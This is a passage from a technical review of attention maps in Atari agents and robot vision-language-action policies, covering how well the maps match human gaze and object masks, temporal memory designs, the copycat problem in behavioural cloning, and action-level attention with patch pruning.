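During training, the agents' similarity to human gaze rose along with their game score, with an average correlation of 0.81. Two quantities that both rise over training will usually correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated. But the agents' similarity to a map of motion correlated much less with score (0.40), and their similarity to a map of colour, brightness and orientation had a weak negative correlation with it (−0.26). Guo and colleagues also compared agents trained with other algorithms in five games, and the better-performing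 agents again had more human-like maps, with a correlation of 0.63.

Human gaze doesn't cover everything that matters, though. People rarely look at their own character, which is one of the main targets in Mott and colleagues' maps, and they remember slow-changing things instead of checking them constantly. Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor, which sets how heavily an agent weighs distant rewards. The Breakout agent was most sensitive to the ball at 0.9, much as a person would be, but to the number of lives left at 0.9999. In Seaquest, higher discount factors shifted sensitivity from an approaching enemy to the oxygen bar, which is relevant because the submarine has to surface for air. A map can therefore disagree with human gaze and still mark something relevant.

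Guo and colleagues then looked at the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' maps were less human-like than usual, and in one example the agent missed an enemy that the human map marked. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like than usual. One Pac-Man agent's map marked both Pac-Man and the ghost, but the agent still ran into the ghost. Guo and colleagues interpret the first result as a failure of perception and the second as a bad decision based on good perception. But the maps in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest may have been more human-like simply because an enemy is usually very close just before a death, which gives the agent and the person the same obvious target.

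They also tested frames from expert play that the agents had never reached. Similarity dropped in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, probably because those frames contain new objects. In one frame, the Montezuma agent was sensitive to a familiar ladder but not to an enemy it had never seen. The pasted fish in Seaquest was a familiar enemy in an unfamiliar place, which may be an easier test.

*CR-Eyes* (2026) models an agent that has to choose where to look, and the agent's viewing pattern also differs systematically from the gaze data. But the agent's best average score in Seaquest was 68, compared with about 65,000 for the recorded players, so the two viewing patterns come from very different play.

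### Three measures for robot policies

A robot simulator provides exact labels for which pixels belong to which object, so researchers can score an attention map instead of describing it. Shi and colleagues scored maps from OpenVLA and π0.5 this way on the ten long tasks of LIBERO-10. In the formulas below, A_j is the action queries' average attention to patch j at one step, and the mask M is the set of patches that show the task's objects, the robot, or both.

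Attention mass is the share of the attention that falls inside the mask:

Mass = Σ_{j in M} A_j / Σ_j A_j

The peak-hit rate is the share of steps at which the single patch with the largest weight lies inside the mask. The third measure, intersection over union (IoU), takes the set H of the 10% of patches with the largest weights and computes

IoU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

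| Measure | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on robot and objects | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Peak-hit rate on robot and objects | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| IoU with robot and objects | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| IoU with objects only | 0.15 | 0.14 |

OpenVLA's most-attended patch is almost always on the robot or a relevant object, while π0.5's is elsewhere in more than a third of the steps. Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 spreads its attention more broadly. A background patch may instead sometimes get a large weight for no useful reason, which would lower the hit rate and leave the mass almost unchanged. These averages are consistent with both explanations.

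Most LIBERO-10 tasks have two subgoals, so Shi and colleagues also scored the first and second halves of each run separately. In the task "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", π0.5's attention moved from the stove to the pot, which they take as a sign that the policy tracks its progress through the task. But the attention may simply have followed the gripper, which goes to the stove first and the pot second. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5's action tokens attend mostly to the area near the gripper, and that their attention to the requested object falls as the gripper gets further from it. Checking whether attention reaches the pot before the gripper starts moving towards it would help to distinguish between these explanations.

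The scores for the halves are also hard to reconcile with those for the whole run. OpenVLA's mass is 0.54 in the first half and 0.56 in the second, so its overall 0.59 can't be an average of the two. Perhaps the masks for the halves covered only the current subgoal's object.

### What chance would give

An IoU of 0.20 or a mass of 0.59 can't be judged without knowing how large the mask is. For example, an image might have 256 patches, with 26 in the top 10% and 40 in the mask. If half of the top patches, 13, fall inside the mask, the two sets together contain 26 + 40 − 13 = 53 patches, and the IoU is 13/53, or about 0.25. If the 26 patches were picked at random, about 4 would fall inside the mask (26 × 40/256), for an IoU of about 0.07. If all 26 fell inside, the IoU would be only 26/40, or 0.65, because the mask is larger than the selection. So 0.25 is well above chance and not very far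 from halfway to the maximum.

The same arithmetic for other mask sizes shows how much depends on them:

| Patches in the mask | Mass and hit rate by chance | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Shi and colleagues don't give a chance level for their measures or say how large the masks are. Both models' attention mass would be about four times chance with a 40-patch mask, but only about one and a half times chance with a 100-patch mask, which is possible if the arm fills much of the view.

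The IoU scores put a ceiling on the chance level. The top patches make up a tenth of the image, so an IoU of 0.20 is impossible if the mask covers much more than half of it. Chance mass is therefore at most about 0.5, and both models are above that. They could be anywhere from slightly to several times better than chance, and the mask's average share of the image, which the paper doesn't report, would have narrowed that range.

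Mask size also weakens one of Shi and colleagues' conclusions. Both models' attention has a higher IoU with the robot and objects together than with the objects alone, which they take as a sign that attention covers the whole area where robot and object interact. But enlarging the mask from 10 to 40 patches more than doubles the IoU expected by chance and raises the maximum possible IoU from 0.38 to 0.65, so some of the difference would appear even if the robot attracted no special attention.

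Random patches are a weak baseline. LIBERO's main camera is fixed and its objects barely move between runs of a task, so a map copied from one run and never updated would score well on the next. A stronger baseline would score each map against the mask from a different task, much as shuffled AUC does for gaze. Another would score the model before its robot training, as Guo and colleagues did with untrained agents. Shi and colleagues compare maps from before and after fine-tuning on robot data. Attention moves from the background towards the robot and objects, but they show this only in pictures, without scores.

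Zhang and colleagues divide the attention on an object's patches by the average over the image, so a score of 1 means no preference, whatever the object's size. They also move the objects, which a fixed attention map would not follow.

### Why studies can disagree

Two studies of the same policy can reach opposite conclusions because they define relevance differently. When π0.5 starts to reach for an object, much of its action attention is near the gripper. This counts as a success if the mask includes the robot and a failure if it includes only the object. The camera also matters, since in Zhang and colleagues' results action attention to the object falls with distance particularly sharply in the wrist camera's image. π0.5's mass of 0.63 here therefore doesn't contradict its alignment score of only 16.3% in ActGaze, another study of robot attention.

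The choice of layers and heads can matter just as much. Suppose one of eight heads puts 80% of its weight on a mug and the other seven put 5% each. Averaged over all eight heads, the weight on the mug is about 14%, but a researcher who picks a single head could report either 5% or 80%.

There is no standard way to get a single map from a policy's attention. *ATA* (2026), which highlights task-relevant objects in the policy's input images, uses the attention from one designated layer. *Look Where It Matters* (2026), which gives the policy an enlarged crop of the region it attends to, averages over heads and some of the denoising steps. It then combines the layers by attention rollout, which multiplies their attention matrices to estimate how much of each patch could have reached an action token through the layers. To pick the crop, it looks for a window with clearly more attention than the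 ring around it, to avoid centring the crop on an isolated peak, whereas the peak-hit rate depends entirely on a single peak.

Simulation provides object masks, but for real camera images a person or a segmentation model has to draw them, and their errors affect the score. Even in simulation the patches are coarse, and a small object may cover only a few of them. Shi and colleagues list both the masks and the patch resolution among the limitations of their IoU measure. High scores on LIBERO also don't establish that attention would land as well in a real kitchen, with shadows, clutter and objects out of their usual places.

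### Selected heatmaps

Many papers do not score their maps at all. Nikulin and colleagues surveyed nine earlier studies that built attention or similar maps into agents. Seven reported only the reward, and two compared their maps with human gaze data.

The same habit appears in robotics. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot policy using both successful and failed attempts. To show the effect on attention, the paper overlays the weights between action tokens and image patches on a few camera images. It reports that the hotspot "consistently lands on the manipulated object across scenes", and concludes that the policy bases its decisions on the places where contact matters. It gives no attention mass, hit rate or IoU, and a heatmap can't establish that the policy's decisions depend on those places.

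Their maps also colour only the top 3–10% of the attention mass, so at least 90% is invisible. Shi and colleagues found that 37% of π0.5's attention fell outside the robot and objects, and a map like this could leave out most of it.

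## What is temporal attention meant to select, and does it find the right past frames?

Temporal attention is meant to select the past frames that give a policy information missing from the current image. A single image doesn't show motion, such as the direction of the ball in Breakout, or objects hidden behind the robot's arm or inside a closed drawer. It often doesn't show how much of the task the robot has already done, either.

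Suppose a robot has to press a red, a green and a blue button, in that order, and each button springs back up. When the arm is raised between presses, the camera image looks the same whether the robot has pressed no buttons, one or two. A policy that receives only this image has no basis for choosing the next button. *NativeMEM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 completed none of its 100 trials on a simulated task of this kind.

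In this example, the past frame that matters is easy to identify. If the last press was green, the next must be blue, so the policy only has to find the most recent press. Once the policy has seen the second press, it no longer needs the first, and the many frames of the arm travelling add little.

### How policies read the past

The most direct design lets every patch in several frames attend to every other. With N patches per frame and F frames, each patch is compared with N × F keys. Divided space-time attention, a design from video classification, splits this into two steps. Each patch first attends to the patches at the same position in the other frames, then to the patches in its own frame, which takes roughly N + F comparisons. For 121 patches and 5 frames, that is about 126 comparisons per patch instead of 605.

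In a master's thesis, *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021) tested joint and divided attention in Atari agents. On Pong, the agents learned about equally well, but training took 21.1 hours with joint attention and 3.8 hours with divided attention. The Pac-Man scores, 2,100 for the divided agent and 855 for the joint one, aren't a fair comparison because the joint agent received images a quarter of the size.

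Attending to one position over time doesn't follow a moving object. A ball crossing the screen appears at any one position for only a frame or two, so the policy has to combine several positions to recover its path. The design suits the button panel better, provided the camera is fixed, because each button stays in one place and the image there changes when the gripper reaches it.

Storing minutes of history as patches takes many tokens. Three cameras, each sampled three times a second, produce 540 images a minute, or 138,240 tokens at 256 patches per image. NativeMEM, which builds on π0.5, keeps one token per image, so the same minute takes 540 tokens. It feeds each image's patches and one extra learned token into a copy of π0.5's vision encoder, where the extra token collects information from the patches by attention. A linear projection then turns the extra token's output into the memory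 token for that image. The policy appends all the memory tokens to its usual input, and its action tokens can attend to them as they do to the rest of the input.

Wang and colleagues first freeze the rest of the policy and train only the memory encoder, using the ordinary action-prediction loss. They then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the policy on the target task. When they trained the whole policy in the first stage, average success over five simulated tasks fell from 84.0% to 23.2%. They attribute the drop to the rest of the policy adapting to lower the loss, which left little for the memory tokens to learn.

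*CondenseVLA* (Hong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compresses the history into six slots. The policy reduces each frame to a single feature vector and, in its main configuration, keeps the last 20. Each slot has its own learned query and attends to all 20 frames. The part of the network that generates actions receives the six slots and the current frame, however long the history is.

The values contain information about when each frame was recorded, but the keys don't. A slot can therefore select a kind of frame, such as one with the gripper on a button, and its output can include when that frame occurred. It can't directly select the frame from ten steps ago. Its query is a "what" query, in the terms used earlier for the Atari agent of Mott and colleagues.

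An extra training loss also shapes the slots' weights:

L_div = MSE(ĀĀᵀ, I)

Each row of Ā holds one slot's weights over the 20 frames, and I is the identity matrix. The loss pushes the off-diagonal entries of ĀĀᵀ, which measure the overlap between pairs of slots, towards 0. It also pushes the diagonal entries towards 1, which a slot can reach only by putting all its weight on one frame. A slot that spreads its weight evenly over the 20 frames has a diagonal entry of 0.05.

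This loss therefore partly causes the sharp peaks in the slots' attention maps. Hong and colleagues also average the attention weights over a batch of examples before computing the loss, so it rewards a slot for attending to the same position in the history every time, regardless of what happened there. That works against selecting moments by their content, although the loss has a small weight in training.

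*TemporalFlow-VLA* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) leaves attention less to choose, because the policy always receives the current frame and the frames from 8 and 15 steps earlier. The policy, also based on π0.5, outputs actions in chunks of 16, so the two past frames come from roughly the middle and the start of the previous chunk. One learned query, Q8, summarises the change over the last 8 steps. Another, Q15, summarises the change over the last 15 and can also attend to Q8. The action tokens can't attend to patches from the past frames, so they receive information about the past only through these two queries.

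Yang and colleagues give each query a definite meaning by training it to help reconstruct the robot's recent motion. They use recorded joint angles, the robot's geometry and the camera's calibration to calculate where each visible point on the robot's surface moved in the image. If a point on the gripper moved from pixel 100 to pixel 128 in an image 224 pixels wide, the target is 28/224, or 0.125. Only training requires this calculation. With this design, the policy could detect that the arm has just risen from a button, but not that it pressed one more than 15 steps ago.

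In *CroSTAta*, the past changes how the policy attends to the present. Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (2025), in *CroSTAta*, give each token j of the current state the score

score_j = Σ_τ Σ_i (q_τ · k_τi)(s_τi · s_tj) / √(d_K d_S h)

Here τ runs over the current step t and the h steps before it, and i runs over the tokens that describe the state at step τ. The product q · k measures how well the action query at step τ matched token i. The product s · s, called the transition score, measures how token i relates to token j at step t. The square root is the usual scaling, and the softmax runs only over the tokens at step t.

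Suppose a robot has just failed to grasp a peg. During the attempt, its action query matched the peg token with a score of 2. If that earlier token has a transition score of 1.5 with the current peg token and 0.2 with the current hole token, the attempt adds 3.0 to the peg's current score and 0.4 to the hole's, before scaling. The earlier attempt therefore makes the robot attend more to the peg now.

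However, the mechanism averages only values from the current step, and past steps affect only the weights. In the button task, it could use the last press only indirectly, by shifting weight towards the button that comes next.

### Do the peaks fall on the right moments?

Wang and colleagues plotted how much weight the action tokens gave each memory token over a run. In Click Buttons, the weights peak at the three moments when the robot pressed a button. In Put Back Block, the robot moves a block to the centre of the table and later has to return it to the pad it came from. The weights peak at the moment when the robot lifted the block off that pad.

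These are moments a person would choose too, but the plots cover only two tasks, with no score for how well the peaks match the events. Nor did Wang and colleagues remove the frames at the peaks. They did test policies with shorter histories, and the success rates in percent were:

| History | Click Buttons | Click Buttons (hard) | Swap Blocks | Put Back Block | Observe and Pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
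| 2 seconds | 26 | 87 | 0 | 18 | 39 |
| 4 seconds | 69 | 87 | 0 | 18 | 37 |
| 6 seconds | 80 | 88 | 0 | 18 | 44 |
| Full | 94 | 88 | 94 | 100 | 44 |

The results on Put Back Block fit the attention plot well. The pickup probably happened more than six seconds before the robot needed the information, and the policy mostly fails without older frames. Performance on Click Buttons also improves with a longer history. But in the hard version, where all the buttons are the same colour, two seconds of history work almost as well as the full record. It is odd that older frames matter less in this version, because the policy should have more to remember when colour doesn't distinguish the buttons.

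On Swap Blocks, the policy scored 0% with a shortened history, while π0.5 scored 24% with no memory. Missing information alone can't explain why the policy did worse than a model without memory.

A shorter history also removes everything before the cut-off, whether or not the policy attended to it. A more direct test would delete about one second of frames around the pickup, keep the rest, and compare the result with deleting a different second of frames. Deleting a single frame might have no visible effect, because the neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

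A checkout task also provides behavioural evidence that NativeMEM uses its history. After a real robot had scanned several groceries, a person added another item, and the robot scanned only that item and stopped. In one run, it had made four attempts to scan three items because it failed to grasp one the first time, but it still treated the added item as unscanned. This suggests that it was tracking which items it had scanned and not just counting its attempts. These were demonstrations, though, without a success rate for the added-item test.

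The evidence for CroSTAta is weaker. Minelli and colleagues plotted its transition scores over a 15-step history during one run of a peg-insertion task. Early in the run and during a failed first grasp, the scores were highest for recent steps. During the second, successful grasp, earlier steps also had high scores, particularly in two of the eight heads. As the robot approached the hole, the high scores were again on recent steps.

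That would make sense if the policy looks back at its failure in order to correct it. But this is a single run, and the plot shows only one of the two factors in the score. A past step with a high transition score can still have little effect if q · k is small.

Minelli and colleagues also shortened the history of a trained policy at test time. Success in peg insertion fell only modestly, and in a cube-stacking task it sometimes rose. Yet their design had achieved 18.3% success in peg insertion, compared with 7.7% for standard attention over the same history. The benefit may come largely from how the history shaped the policy during training. Minelli and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are short and don't fundamentally require memory, so these tasks are a poor test of whether attention can find an important moment.

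Hong and colleagues set one slot at a time to zero, rather than removing individual frames. Performance dropped sharply for one slot and less for others. This shows that the policy depends on its slots, but because a slot can blend up to 20 frames, it doesn't show which moments matter.

They also replaced the learned slots with copies of the oldest and newest frames in the history, a choice based on where the slots' attention tended to fall. Success on a set of simulated tasks dropped from 70.8% to 55.2%. The learned slots evidently provide something the two end frames don't, but the action decoder was never trained on such input, which may explain part of the drop.

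### Temporal-causal maps in Atari

Researchers can also map what an agent uses from the past without relying on attention weights. In *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to identify what Atari agents use from the last four frames, which they receive as input. The network produces a mask with values between 0 and 1 that fades out parts of each frame. It is trained to hide as much as possible while keeping the agent's actions and estimates of future reward the same as with the unmasked frames.

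Shi and colleagues add up the changes in behaviour over a whole sequence of steps, so they call the maps temporal-causal. In Enduro, the maps mainly kept the cars in the two most recent frames, and the same car became less prominent as its frame got older.

They then hid part of the content of chosen frames while the agents played. Hiding it in any one of the three older frames caused no obvious loss, while hiding it in the current frame did more damage. Play nearly collapsed when they hid it in the last three frames, including the current one. Hiding it in all three older frames but not the current one was much less harmful.

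An agent can work out a ball's direction from the current frame and any single earlier one, so the earlier frames can substitute for each other. Removing them one at a time makes each look unimportant, but this doesn't show that the older frames are useless. A test of NativeMEM that deleted only one frame around a button press would have the same problem.

These four frames cover only a moment of play, so the experiment gives some evidence about how agents perceive motion but little about whether attention can find an event from a minute ago.

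### Swapping and shuffling the past

Instead of removing the past, Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, replaced it with the past of another episode. They tested Octo, an open robot policy that receives the current frame and the previous one, on pairs of frames from robot recordings. At one layer at a time, they overwrote the vectors for the previous frame with those from a different recording and measured how much the action changed. A value of 0 means no effect and 1 means full dependence on the history. They did this with the current frame intact and again with it blacked out:

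| Layer of the swap | Current frame intact | Current frame blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Past frames influence Octo's actions even in ordinary conditions. In the table, the swap at layer 0 had about three quarters as much effect with the current frame intact as with it blacked out. Liao and Cao draw a stronger conclusion than the table supports, that Octo uses history only as a fallback when the current frame is lost. In a separate comparison at layer 4, blacking out the current frame significantly increased the effect of the swap, but blurring or partly covering it didn't.

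They also interpret the small values from layer 6 onwards as a sign that the policy stops reading its history there. But the values could be small because the tokens that produce the action already contain the necessary information. A swap at the last layer can't have much effect in any case, because no later layer can carry the change to the action.

Nearly everything Octo stores about the past is also visible in the present. Using a linear probe, a simple model for reading information out of the network's vectors, Liao and Cao could partly reconstruct the previous frame's content, with an R² of 0.39. After they subtracted what the current frame already predicted, the best R² was 0.02. This is unsurprising because the two frames were recorded close together. An automatic search of 250 frame pairs found only 3 in which something had become hidden, so storing anything else would have been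 of little use to the policy in these recordings.

A second model, CronusVLA, behaved differently. Swapping its history changed the action more when the current frame was intact (0.050) than when it was blacked out (0.036). Robot policies therefore don't all follow the same rule for when to use the past. Both models were tested only on recorded images, so the results don't show whether these changes in action would affect a robot's success.

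Yang and colleagues tested the order of the frames as well as their content, starting with a baseline that simply received three extra frames. Removing those frames raised its action-prediction loss by about 4.6%, but shuffling them made almost no difference. The baseline was using some information from the past frames, but apparently not the direction of motion, which depends on their order.

In TemporalFlow-VLA, removing the history raised the loss on all six tasks tested, and so did swapping its two old frames. The swap raised the loss more than removal did on five of the six. This shows that the policy depends on order, but some of the effect may come from giving it a sequence that never occurred in training. The loss was again measured on recorded data, and Yang and colleagues caution that it is not a substitute for measuring success on the robot.

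### The copycat problem

A policy can depend on past frames for the wrong reason. Two consecutive frames show how the arm has just moved, and therefore roughly which command the demonstrator just gave. People usually continue what they are doing, so repeating that command is a good guess at the next one. The behavioural cloning loss rewards a correct guess regardless of how the policy arrived at it.

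Suppose a demonstration of the button task has 300 steps, and the command changes on 15 of them. A policy that always repeats the previous command matches the demonstration on 285 steps, or 95%. The 15 steps it gets wrong include every moment when the arm should stop, press or head for another button.

The error grows once the policy controls the robot. During training, the previous command came from a person who knew when to change it, but now it comes from the policy itself. If the arm pauses above the panel, the recent frames show it stationary, so the policy predicts no movement, and the next frame shows it stationary again.

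*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named this the copycat problem. It explains how a policy that sees several frames can predict demonstrations better than a single-frame policy but perform worse when it has to act. An attention map is little help in detecting the problem, because a copycat would attend to the most recent frames, and so would a policy that correctly tracks a moving ball.

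Their remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy learns to make this difficult while keeping what it needs to predict the next action. Some information about the previous action may be useful for choosing the next one, so the aim is to remove only the excess.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) instead gives more weight in the loss to steps where the demonstrator's action changes abruptly. In the example above, giving each of the 15 changes 19 times the weight of an ordinary step would make them count as much as the other 285 steps together, so copying the previous action would be correct for only half of the total weight. The method has to identify when copying would fail, but not which past frame matters.

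*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) trains a memory module to predict the difference between the next action and the previous one. If an arm has been moving right at 3 centimetres per second, the difference is zero if it should continue and −3 if it should stop. The previous speed alone doesn't determine which case applies, so the module has to detect evidence of a change. The policy combines the module's features with the current image, but training the policy doesn't alter the module, so it can't turn the module back into a store of past actions.

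### Do longer histories still hurt?

Several recent results look like examples of the copycat problem. Hong and colleagues trained a policy without slots on increasingly long histories. Its success rate fell steadily, from 58.4% with the original six frame features to 57.3% with a 10-frame history, 53.1% with 20 frames and 47.9% with 30. Each figure comes from 96 trials, so neighbouring values are hard to tell apart.

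Temporal attention is meant to keep extra frames from hurting a policy by giving the useless ones little weight, but it apparently failed to do so in some cases. In experiments by Minelli and colleagues, policies with standard attention over the full history sometimes did worse than a policy with no history. In a 2026 navigation study, a policy with two frames succeeded 71.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for one that used learned attention over five.

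None of these comparisons establishes that the policies were copying, because extra frames also make training harder and give the policy more spurious correlations to learn. A more specific test would compare how often the policy and the demonstrators repeat their previous command, especially when the demonstrators change course.

Wang and colleagues got mixed results in NativeMEM when they gave π0.5 four uncompressed past frames at full resolution. Success fell from 24% to 9% on Swap Blocks but rose from 11% to 18% on Put Back Block and from 9% to 20% on Observe and Pickup. The compressed memory reached 94%, 100% and 44% on the same tasks. It also covered a much longer period, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from compression.

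Some newer policies may have the opposite fault. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that recent diffusion policies often fail to capture important links between past and future actions. They make the policy predict its past actions along with its future ones, which forces it to retain information that the 2020 method was designed to remove.

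The two remedies don't necessarily conflict, because the policies differ. A policy that outputs one action at a time can do well in training by repeating the last command. For a policy that outputs 16 or 50 actions at once, repeating that command becomes a worse guess towards the end of the chunk, which weakens the incentive to copy but doesn't remove it.

TemporalFlow-VLA partly tests this. Its training makes the two queries encode the robot's own recent motion, which is exactly the information a copycat policy would use. On 12 simulated tasks, success rose from 83.2% to 85.5% in standard scenes and from 83.6% to 84.2% in randomised ones when this training target was added. With 1,200 trials per figure, gains this small could be chance, but there is no sign that the motion information did harm.

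Information about recent actions can help even a policy that has no visual memory. On three real-robot tasks, Wang and colleagues compared π0.5 with a version that makes successive action chunks continuous. Neither version remembered past images, but continuity raised average success from 14.7% to 34.7%. NativeMEM reached 98.7%, so continuity couldn't replace a record of what had happened.

The clearest controlled evidence for selecting from past frames comes from RMBench, a set of simulated tasks that require memory. Hong and colleagues gave two policies the same 20 past frames, one with slots and one without. The policy with slots succeeded in 194 of 900 trials, and the one without succeeded in 129. The advantage was 10.6 percentage points on tasks that depend on one past observation, but only 3.0 points on tasks that depend on several. The slots also add about 100 million parameters, so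 better selection may not fully explain the advantage.

Both policies failed every trial of RMBench's Press Button task, which requires the robot to read numbers and press buttons the right number of times. NativeMEM succeeded in only 5% of trials, even with a separate system to read the numbers, and in 32% when there was just one button. Remembering earlier presses is only part of the difficulty, since the policies also have to count them and press reliably.

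## What does action-level attention select?

Action-level attention is meant to select the information needed to judge a particular action. If a submarine in Seaquest has one fish above it and another below, the upper fish matters for judging whether to go up, and the lower one for judging whether to go down.

Researchers use "action-level attention" for three mechanisms. Some game-playing agents have a separate attention query for each possible move. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the tokens that become the robot's next commands attend to the image. In a policy that predicts a chunk of actions at once, those actions also attend to each other.

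### One query for each possible move

Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Action Q-Transformer*, built an Atari agent that produces a separate attention map for each move. For every action a, the agent estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking that action in state s. It then takes the action with the highest value. The estimate has two parts. The state value V(s) measures how promising the situation is regardless of the next move, and the advantage Adv(s, a) measures how much the move itself adds:

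Q(s, a) = V(s) + Adv(s, a) − (1/n) Σ Adv(s, aᵢ)

Here n is the number of actions, so the last term subtracts the average advantage. Breakout has four actions. If the advantage of "Left" is 4 and the other three advantages are 0, the average is 1. With a V of 6, "Left" then gets a Q of 6 + 4 − 1 = 9, and the others get 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. Without the last term, the network could add 10 to every advantage and subtract 10 from V without changing any Q, so the split between V and the advantages would be arbitrary.

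A transformer can compute the state value V from its encoder's output and each action's advantage from that action's output in the decoder. Convolutional layers first turn the frame into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, which attend to each other in the encoder. The decoder has one learned query per action. These queries attend to each other and then to the encoder's 49 patches.

V adds the same amount to every action's value, so it can't change which action ranks highest. Explaining a choice therefore means comparing the decoder's maps for several actions. "Right" may win because of something good on the right or because something bad lowers the advantage of "Left".

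The queries also depend only on the actions, so after training they are the same in every frame and only the keys change. A query for "UpRight" can find a fish above the submarine only if the patch showing the fish already contains information about the submarine's position, which the encoder can supply.

Itaya and colleagues show attention maps from a few moments of play. In Breakout, the encoder's attention fell on the paddle as it hit the ball, and on the part of the wall with the fewest blocks left. In one frame, the decoder's maps for "Right" and "Left" marked the areas on those sides of the paddle. In another, with the ball approaching, all four action maps marked the paddle, more strongly for actions with higher values.

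In Seaquest, the encoder's attention fell on fish throughout, but on the oxygen gauge only when oxygen was running out. The decoder's map for "UpRight" highlighted one fish and its map for "DownRight" highlighted another. Itaya and colleagues conclude that each action's map highlights the fish that the action would move the submarine towards. But they describe the two fish as at the upper left and lower left, so the actions match the directions of the fish only vertically.

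All of this is based on visual inspection. The paper shows maps for only 4 of Seaquest's 18 actions, doesn't count how often the patterns occur, and doesn't test how changing the image affects the action values. The Seaquest maps come from a version of the agent that spent the first half of training partly copying another agent's action values, because the original version had scored poorly.

An action's advantage depends on the image only through that action's attention in the decoder, so an experimenter could test the attention maps by erasing the upper fish and checking whether the advantage of "UpRight" falls by more than that of "DownRight". The result might still not match the map exactly, because the encoder can spread information about a fish to other patches.

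### Action tokens attending to the image

Most robotics papers use "action-level attention" to mean the attention from a VLA's action tokens to the image. These tokens are part of the command the VLA is about to issue, since it doesn't score a list of possible moves.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-Pruner*, the work behind the two sets of OpenVLA patches compared earlier, give each patch m two scores:

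S_vl[m] = (1/(M + N)) Σ A_vl[i, m]

S_act[m] = (1/K) Σ A_act[i, m]

The model first processes its M patches and N text tokens, and S_vl is the average attention that patch m receives from all of them during this step. The model then produces K action tokens, and S_act is the average attention that patch m receives from those. Liu and colleagues treat S_vl as a measure of how much a patch matters for understanding the scene, and S_act as how much it matters for moving the arm.

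Whether the overlap between the two sets, about 50% on average and often under 30% in single rollouts, is large or small depends on how many patches go into each set. If two sets each contain a quarter of the image and have nothing to do with each other, about a quarter of the patches in one will also be in the other. For OpenVLA's 256 patches:

| Patches in each set | Overlap by chance | An overlap of 50% is | An overlap of 30% is |
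|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (12.5%) | 12.5% | 4 times chance | 2.4 times chance |
| 64 (25%) | 25% | twice chance | 1.2 times chance |
| 128 (50%) | 50% | equal to chance | well below chance |

With the smallest sets, the two scores would agree far more than unrelated maps do, but with the largest, an average overlap of 50% would be no more than unrelated maps produce. We can tell from the percentages alone that the two maps differ, but not by how much.

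Some of the difference between S_vl and S_act may also come from the number and order of tokens rather than from the distinction between understanding and moving. OpenVLA's instructions take roughly 40 text tokens, so about 86% of the queries behind S_vl come from image patches. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the first patch can receive attention from all 296 tokens, while the last can receive it only from itself and the 40 text tokens. This favours patches early in the sequence, usually the top of the image, whatever they show. Action tokens come after all the patches, so S_act doesn't have this bias.

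*LiLa-WAM* (2026) offers a more direct comparison because the robot policy it describes has a separate token for task-level information. That token attended mainly to the objects in the task, such as a fan and the pad it had to go on, while the action tokens attended more to the arm and gripper. The contrast differed slightly in maps of individual layers, with the task token attending more to the place where the fan would go and the action tokens more to the fan itself. The evidence is again a set of pictures, but it fits the finding that π0.5's action tokens attend mostly to the area near the gripper.

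### Are the selected patches enough to act on?

VLA-Pruner deletes patches to speed up the policy, but this also tests its selection. If the robot still succeeds with only the selected patches, they contain enough information for the task.

The policy needs to delete patches before it has produced an action, so the current S_act isn't available. Liu and colleagues estimate it from the previous three steps, with weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, the largest for the most recent. This works because the patches that the action tokens attend to most change little from one step to the next. The method pools the top patches under both scores, then trims the pool to the required size by keeping patches that differ from one another. It deletes the rest at the third layer.

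The table gives average success rates, in percent, on the four LIBERO suites. FastV ranks patches by attention at the reading stage. DivPrune keeps patches that look different from each other, without using attention.

| Policy and method | All patches | 50% deleted | 75% deleted | 87.5% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, VLA-Pruner | 75.8 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| OpenVLA, FastV | 75.8 | 73.9 | 66.7 | 48.8 |
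| OpenVLA, DivPrune | 75.8 | 70.2 | 61.4 | 44.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Pruner | 95.4 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 82.4 |
| π0, VLA-Pruner | 94.0 | 95.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

When half the patches are removed, even DivPrune, which ignores attention, keeps most of OpenVLA's performance, so success at this level is weak evidence about attention. When only 32 of 256 patches remain, FastV does only slightly better than pruning without attention, while VLA-Pruner beats FastV by almost 19 percentage points. Performance drops most on long tasks, where OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of continuous actions, falls from 90.7% to 68.8%.

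Liu and colleagues also argue that deleting half the patches improves the policy by removing noise. But OpenVLA's gain of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance, since each average covers 2,000 episodes and has a standard error of about 1 point.

VLA-Pruner's lead over FastV suggests that S_act is useful, but some of that lead may come from VLA-Pruner also removing similar patches, which FastV doesn't do. In a separate comparison, though, the full method did better than selecting by either score alone.

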